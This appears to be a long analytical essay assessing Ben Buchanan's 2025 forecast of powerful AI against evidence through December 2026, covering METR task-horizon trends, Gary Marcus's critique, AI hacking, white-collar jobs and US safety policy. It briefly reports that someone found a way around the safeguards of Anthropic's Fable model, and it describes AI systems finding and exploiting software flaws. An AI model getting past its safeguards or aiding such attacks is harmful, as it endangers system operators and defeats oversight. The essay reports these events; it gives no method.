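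The slope of this trend line is more reliable than the individual points on it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) notes that if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, the predicted dates would move by only about two years, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. ErnestScribbler (2026), a blogger who redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation, while one plausible kind of error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. However, the same proportional increase in horizon is not equally hard at every length. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are nearly the same difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going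 from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble jobs. A 50 percent success rate is poor for an employee, and Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80 percent success was four to six times shorter. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and models did worse on messier ones. On some of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI's results were in line with the contractors' times. So a task that a model can do, and that takes a newcomer eight hours, may take someone who knows the project only an hour.

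METR's next update dealt with some of this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results roughly fit Buchanan's distinction between key parts of a demanding job and the whole job.

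### A sceptic's case

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the forecast in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, published the day after the episode came out. He accepted the definition of AGI that Buchanan had used but saw "almost zero chance" of it in two to three years. Marcus listed four abilities that he thought AGI must have and current models lacked: reliably applying an abstraction to cases unlike their training examples, reasoning over abstractions, keeping track of individuals without making things up, and understanding complicated sentences. He gave the example of multiplication, which a pocket calculator always gets right but a recent OpenAI reasoning model still got wrong for very long numbers. He had drawn up the same list for a book published in 2001, and said that no one had found a principled solution to any of the four problems in the quarter century since. He found it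 hard to believe that all of them would be solved at once.

Marcus also complained that Klein and Buchanan had left out recent bad news. GPT-4.5, which he took to be OpenAI's failed attempt at GPT-5, had received mixed reviews after years of work. Grok 3 was fifteen times the size of Grok 2 and, in his view, a disappointment. These were fair points to raise against any argument that depended on scaling, and the episode would have been better if it had answered them.

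But Marcus was mostly criticizing Klein, and much of his argument does not apply to Buchanan, who also doubted that AI would meet the full definition within four years. Marcus said less about the weaker forecast. Models had gone from two-second tasks to fifty-minute ones without a principled solution to any of his four problems, so it is not obvious that they needed one to take over large parts of office work. Unreliability does limit what an employer can hand over, and METR's 80 percent figures support him on that point. But that is an argument about how fast the horizon would grow, and he did not offer a rate of his own.

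He praised Buchanan for calling for "intellectual humility" near the end, which he at first took as doubt about the timing. Klein then wrote to him that Buchanan had probably meant uncertainty about what to do. The transcript supports Klein's reading, because Buchanan said at the same point that the technology was coming "pretty soon".

### Hacking, surveillance and jobs

Buchanan's most precise prediction was about hacking, his original subject. He said stronger AI would help attackers find and exploit software flaws, but would also help defenders write safer code and notice intruders. He expected a transition period in which old systems, built without the new defences, would be more exposed to well-equipped attackers. Klein assumed this meant most people's devices. Buchanan disagreed, because phone makers regularly send out security fixes and bundle them with new emojis so that people install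 them. He worried more about power systems and server mainframes that might be two decades old.

He also worried about security at the AI companies, because a rival state would want to steal a leading model. He said that people at some San Francisco house parties talked about their techniques, though they did not share the models themselves.

On surveillance, Buchanan returned to the central question of *The New Fire*, whether AI favours autocracies. He cited the saying that heaven is high and the emperor is far away. Even in an autocracy, people once had some privacy because the country was too big for the state to watch everyone. AI could take that privacy away, which Buchanan found terrifying. Klein asked about the United States. Citing the economist Sam Hammond, he said that many American laws would be unbearable if the police enforced them perfectly, and that legislators had written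 them assuming that enforcement takes scarce human labour. Buchanan shared his discomfort. He saw an advantage in that a machine might treat like cases alike, but he feared bias and a "fundamental encroachment on rights" if police forces used AI without checks.

Klein also argued that AI could give spy agencies a reason to collect more. An agency that already collects more than its analysts can read gains little from one more intercepted message, but if AI can read everything, each message becomes worth having. Buchanan said this was basically true, and that it made legal limits on collection more important. While in office, he had recommended using AI for exactly this kind of analysis, so the danger he described comes partly from a use he supported.

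Buchanan was vaguer about jobs. He leaned towards expecting a large effect, though he noted that he was not a labour economist, and he thought it would reach some firms and industries well before others. Klein thought this unevenness would be destabilizing. He imagined new companies where one person oversees seven AI systems, and unemployment tripling among marketing graduates while other graduates hardly notice. Buchanan replied hopefully that AI would let a 19-year-old do things that were previously out of reach, and that initiative would count for more as intelligence became easier to come by. That could well make the economy livelier, but it is little comfort to someone who has trained for the wrong job, and Buchanan agreed that protecting workers through the change would be very hard.

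Buchanan's hope that the United States would use its lead over China to improve safety had a serious weakness, because whoever holds office decides how to use the lead. When he described the limits that the Biden administration had set on military AI, Klein replied, "you're not in power anymore." The new administration had already indicated that it would rather go faster. Marcus also questioned how much the lead was worth, since rivals had recently copied almost every advance within months.

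### Railways and nuclear power

Shortly before the interview, Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that governments were too risk-averse about AI. Buchanan agreed with parts of the speech, including its promises to workers, but disagreed that safety and opportunity conflict. He cited the early American railways, where he said crashes and deaths put people off travelling by train until companies adopted air brakes, a standard track width and block signalling, which tells a driver whether another train is on the track ahead. Some of these measures were unpopular at the time, but he argued that they made the railway boom of the late 1800s possible, because people are more willing to use a fast machine if it can stop. He granted that some safety rules do stifle a technology.

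Klein answered by comparing AI to nuclear power. Most nuclear accidents killed few people, but they frightened the public so much that regulators, as the industry's advocates see it, stifled it early on. He expected things to go wrong with AI too, and asked what would make people comfortable continuing with it afterwards. Buchanan called it a profound question and pointed to the AI Safety Institute.

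The two histories can be reconciled. Accidents scared people away in both, but the histories differed in whether anyone could offer a remedy that the public trusted and the industry could afford. A testing institute might help to find one for AI. But in Buchanan's account, the railways got their safety equipment after the crashes, when engineers knew what had gone wrong. His example therefore shows that safety measures can speed adoption, but it gives less support to acting early. It also fits rather well with the attitude Klein attributed to the Trump administration, which was to break things and fix them afterwards.

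Klein also thought that governments were failing to prepare for AI's benefits. For instance, if AI produces many more candidate drugs, slow testing on animals and people will delay their use. Buchanan agreed, and said that the White House had begun to look at clinical trials in 2023 and 2024.

### A forecast without a plan

Klein's main complaint, made near the end, was that people kept telling him perhaps the most transformative technology in history was two or three years off, but when he asked what to do about it, "things get a little hazy." Almost everything the Biden administration had asked of AI companies was voluntary. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who once worked for Klein, made the same complaint in the title of his Understanding AI article, *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, and asked what taking AGI seriously would mean.

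A more drastic version of the complaint is that if the companies are right about what they are building, even a one-in-ten chance of it by 2028 might justify nationalizing them or banning the work, and an official who believes the forecast but proposes a testing institute may not have grasped what it implies. This argument moves too quickly, because a ban has drawbacks of its own, and a government that acts on a forecast it can't check may do great damage if the forecast is wrong. But Buchanan still needs to explain why such large expectations led to such modest measures.

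He replied that officials should understand what a policy will do before they adopt it. He said it was possible to "draw the lines on the graph" and see that something is coming without having a 14-point plan for 2027 or 2028. He thought the chip controls were worth having early because they bought time, and that the Safety Institute would leave the next administration better equipped. That administration would have to decide, among other things, whether to restrict open-weight models and whether to make safety tests compulsory.

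Logically, Buchanan is right. METR's trend gives a date for week-long software tasks, but nobody could work out from it whether programmers or marketing graduates would lose their jobs first. But Klein wanted only "some ideas on the shelf" in case the disruption was severe, and not knowing which disruption will come is a reason to have several plans ready. Buchanan could point to institutions and rules on security, but he had much less to offer on work. He doubted that retraining was the answer and was uneasy about a universal basic income because he thought people need something meaningful to do each day. He said the White House had consulted economists, but anything robust would have needed Congress, so it was "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein replied that policies begin as intellectual exercises, and Buchanan said that was fair.

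## Later statements and the forecast against the evidence to December 2026

By the end of 2025 Buchanan had set out something closer to a plan in *The AI Grand Bargain*, written with Tantum (Teddy) Collins, his former White House colleague, for the November/December issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Buchanan and Collins (2025) argue that the American way of developing AI, which leaves the work to private companies with little public money or direction, is reaching its limits. They think it succeeded for a decade because AI, unlike nuclear weapons or space flight, quickly attracted paying customers, so investors paid for projects that once would have needed a government. They add that the technology companies already knew how to run large data centres.

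Money doesn't solve every problem, though, and their main example is electricity. Anthropic estimated that the United States would need 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. Companies can pay for power plants, but they can't shorten the wait for permits and grid connections. If they build in the Gulf instead, a host government that falls out with Washington could switch off part of the American economy. China already produces more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in some months has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity. The 90-gigawatt figure overstates the contrast, because solar panels and wind turbines produce on average only a fraction of their rated capacity, while data centres run day and night.

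The authors also worry about talent and theft. They cite a Georgetown study which found that 70 percent of top AI researchers based in the United States were born abroad, and they attack the Trump administration's $100,000 fee for skilled-worker visas. A Chinese company that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, avoids the cost of training it. Stolen techniques for using chips efficiently may be even more useful to a country short of chips. Two parts of Buchanan's 2020 triad reappear here, since electricity now limits compute and immigrants supply much of the skill behind the algorithms. The authors say little about data, the input Buchanan thought officials overrated.

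Under the proposed bargain, the government would welcome foreign scientists, help companies defend themselves against spies, and make it easier to build power plants. The companies would let the government test new systems, explain the technology to officials, and help soldiers and intelligence officers use their models. Buchanan and Collins point to Ford, which made a profit building B-24 bombers for the government in the Second World War.

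They admit that grand bargains "often work better as tag lines than as policy", but they don't explain what would happen if the companies took the electricity and visas offered in theirs and gave little back. Testing would remain voluntary. They go a little further than Buchanan did with Klein by naming a condition for tougher rules. If a single user could cause a catastrophe with AI, the government would have to consider "sweeping regulations" even if these hindered innovation somewhat. On jobs, they mention retraining and a "restructured economy", which adds little to what Buchanan told Klein in March.

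Right after Anthropic's electricity estimate, the essay discloses that Buchanan advises AI and cybersecurity companies, including Anthropic. He repeated this to ChinaTalk late in 2025. Neither disclosure gives a starting date, so they don't contradict Klein's description of him in March as independent of the AI companies. An adviser to Anthropic has an interest in policies that would bring AI companies more electricity and better security. But Buchanan had already worked toward both goals in government, so the essay isn't evidence that a client changed his views.

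### Buying time

In the same ChinaTalk interview, published in January 2026, Buchanan said that he saw "no signs of AI progress slowing down" and that it was, if anything, accelerating. His evidence was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses language models to write programs, keeps the ones that score best and tries to improve them. He said that people had done matrix multiplication, a basic operation in training AI, the same way for more than 50 years, and that AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it "23% better".

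That claim combines two results from Google's 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve. One is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from an algorithm that Volker Strassen published in 1969, hence the 50 years. The 23 percent comes from the other result, a better rule for dividing large matrices into blocks that suit Google's chips. It made one operation in training Gemini models 23 percent faster on average and cut total training time by 1 percent, so that operation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the total. AlphaEvolve is still a real case of AI helping to build its successor, as Buchanan said, but a 1 percent saving is weak evidence that progress is accelerating.

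Buchanan was more cautious about what compute can do for the United States. He divided the competition with China into building the best models, spreading them around the world and using them for national security, and thought compute helped mainly with the first. He said that even the best defence of the chip controls is that the lead "buys us time", and that a country gets "zero points" if it wastes that time. Britain and France invented the tank in the First World War, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe in the Second. Buchanan was "deathly afraid" that America would repeat the British and French mistake with AI. He wanted a modern Hyman Rickover, the admiral who built the US nuclear navy, to force the new models into military work. He had seen the problem himself, because for essentially all his time in the White House he could not use these systems on government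 computers, even unclassified ones.

Armies may have little time to adopt AI, whereas the generals of the 1930s had two decades to think about tanks. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan put the American lead over China at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), and added that the race should not come at the expense of safety. At the faster of METR's two rates, a six-month lead means that the best American models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the best Chinese ones can. That is a useful advantage, but an army that takes a year to adopt a new model will lose it before putting the model to use.

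Schneider suggested that a country would be foolhardy to stake everything on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when an enemy could attack its data centres. Buchanan agreed: "I would never advise a nation to bank its entire future on superintelligence." He also would not advise a nation to give up its lead in AI.

His next book with Collins, *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World*, nevertheless has superintelligence in its subtitle. Penguin Random House scheduled it for 10 November 2026. The publisher's description opens with the claim that humanity "may soon" create AI that outperforms people at "virtually every cognitive task". In March 2025 Buchanan had doubted that this would quite happen within four years. The difference is weak evidence that his view had changed, because publishers write these descriptions to sell books and "may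 soon" gives no date. The rest of the description is closer to *The New Fire*. It presents the hardest conflict as one within democracies, between security and liberty and between speed and caution.

### What AI could do by December 2026

Buchanan's March 2025 forecast had several time limits. The "couple of years" he gave for extraordinarily capable systems ends in early March 2027. Another limit, the end of Trump's presidency, falls on 20 January 2029. He also doubted that AI would meet the full definition of AGI within "four years or so", which lasts until about March 2029.

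Buchanan's central forecast has already come true. He expected AI to take over at least key parts of cognitively demanding jobs, and diagnosis is certainly a key part of a doctor's. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI described a direct comparison that it published in *Science*. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, and the physicians, who had reference materials, did so 36 percent of the time. Specialists would probably have done better than generalists on these cases, but the system also outperformed the physicians on more typical emergency cases, 80 percent to 47 percent. The simulation left out examining a real patient and taking responsibility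 for the result, so the study shows AI doing part of a doctor's job very well, but not all of it.

Results in theoretical physics are similar. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Several answers that at first looked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. However, these were well-defined problems, so the test did not measure the ability to choose which problems are worth working on, which is a large part of a physicist's job.

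Buchanan also expected that AI would sometimes outperform people, whatever the field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Claude is also a general-purpose system, which is relevant because Buchanan had predicted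 that AI would be broadly capable as well as occasionally brilliant.

It is less clear that AI models meet the full definition of AGI. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), a set of 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, over repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

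A score of 97 percent can sound close to human and still be too low to rely on. If each step of a twenty-step task had an independent 97 percent chance of being right, the whole task would be right only 54 percent of the time. Gary Marcus had roughly this problem in mind when he complained about reliability in 2025. His forecast of an "almost zero chance" of AGI in two to three years also runs until March 2028. It has not been proved wrong so far, although the models have done a great deal that his list of missing abilities gave little reason to expect.

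In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's stronger performance on verifiable tasks, which a computer can check, and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. Much of the work of managers, lawyers and officials is open-ended, unlike proofs and calculations. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. Buchanan's view is similar. When Schneider complained on ChinaTalk that the Alexa he had bought for his child was "really dumb", Buchanan said that applying AI was still in its "very early innings".

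Buchanan deserves credit for the forecast, although its loose wording made it more likely to come true, and many people at AI companies were saying much the same thing. The result isn't enough to judge how good his unpublished trend lines were. Still, someone who took him seriously in March 2025 would have been much better prepared for 2026 than someone who dismissed the subject as hype.

### Hacking

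Buchanan was too cautious about how soon AI would become good at hacking. He told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that AI was starting to find serious software flaws but that "we have a long way to go". In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which had found flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one in open-source code that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, Buchanan said that something people had long imagined was "finally here". He said the model was better than some of the best human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, or at least close to the very best. Anthropic was a client of his, which the programme disclosed.

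In March 2025 Buchanan had predicted a transition period in which attackers would do well against old systems before better defences caught up. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to shorten that period by giving about 40 companies early access to Mythos so that they could repair their software. Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm critical of the results, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Buchanan had warned that power companies and similar operators would struggle most, because some of their systems have to run for months or years without a break.

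On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). These reports fit the transition Buchanan expected. But the British agency saw nothing new in the attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and it thought ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of them. So far, AI seems to have made poorly maintained systems cheaper to attack, and there is less sign that it has defeated well-maintained ones.

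The British findings also raise doubts about his argument that export controls would slow the spread of abilities like those of Mythos. He reasoned that the model had needed a huge amount of compute, though he couldn't say how long the delay would last. The attackers the British agency described were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. Chip controls don't stop people from reselling access or downloading models that have already been released. They may still slow the spread of the very best hacking tools for a while, which is all that Buchanan claimed.

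### Jobs

Buchanan predicted that AI's effect on work would probably be large and would reach some industries well before others. A November 2026 study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*, found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs.

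The pattern is consistent with AI replacing office work, and the researchers name AI as a possible cause, but they have not shown that it is the cause. In April 2023 ChatGPT was five months old and could do very little office work unsupervised, so something else must explain at least the beginning of the decline. Companies that had overhired during the pandemic, or that faced higher interest rates, would also have cut back.

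The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs. That resembles Klein's worry about marketing graduates more than Buchanan's hope for the 19-year-old who can suddenly do more, since reduced hiring is hardest on people without jobs.

### From voluntary tests to state laws

Safety testing was the part of Buchanan's policy that depended most on goodwill, and in 2026 the Trump administration came close to abandoning the voluntary approach. Companies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model warned that it could endanger critical infrastructure. In early June, according to Lawfare, the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*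 traces the action against Anthropic to 12 June, when Amazon told senior officials about a way around the safeguards in Fable, Anthropic's more widely released version of the model. The White House responded by putting both versions under export controls, the same kind of tool that Buchanan had helped use against China. Officials lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

The episode makes it less reassuring to developers that testing is voluntary. No federal law required them to submit a model, but they had learned that the government could stop a release at short notice and without any settled standard. Buchanan's old reporting requirement looks very mild compared with that power, and a clear rule might well have been easier for developers to work under.

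States have meanwhile made some duties compulsory. California has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York will do the same from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois, which goes furthest, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of the three states requires companies to pass a government test before releasing a model.

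Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the White House has reached an Accord on Super Intelligence with six leading developers and created a task force to carry it out. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the industry set up its own body to set safety and security standards. A formal agreement between the state and the AI companies is close to what Buchanan and Collins had called for a year earlier. But they wanted the government's own testing institute to set standards and examine the models. If the industry polices itself, officials would depend on the companies' word as much as Buchanan had in the White House.
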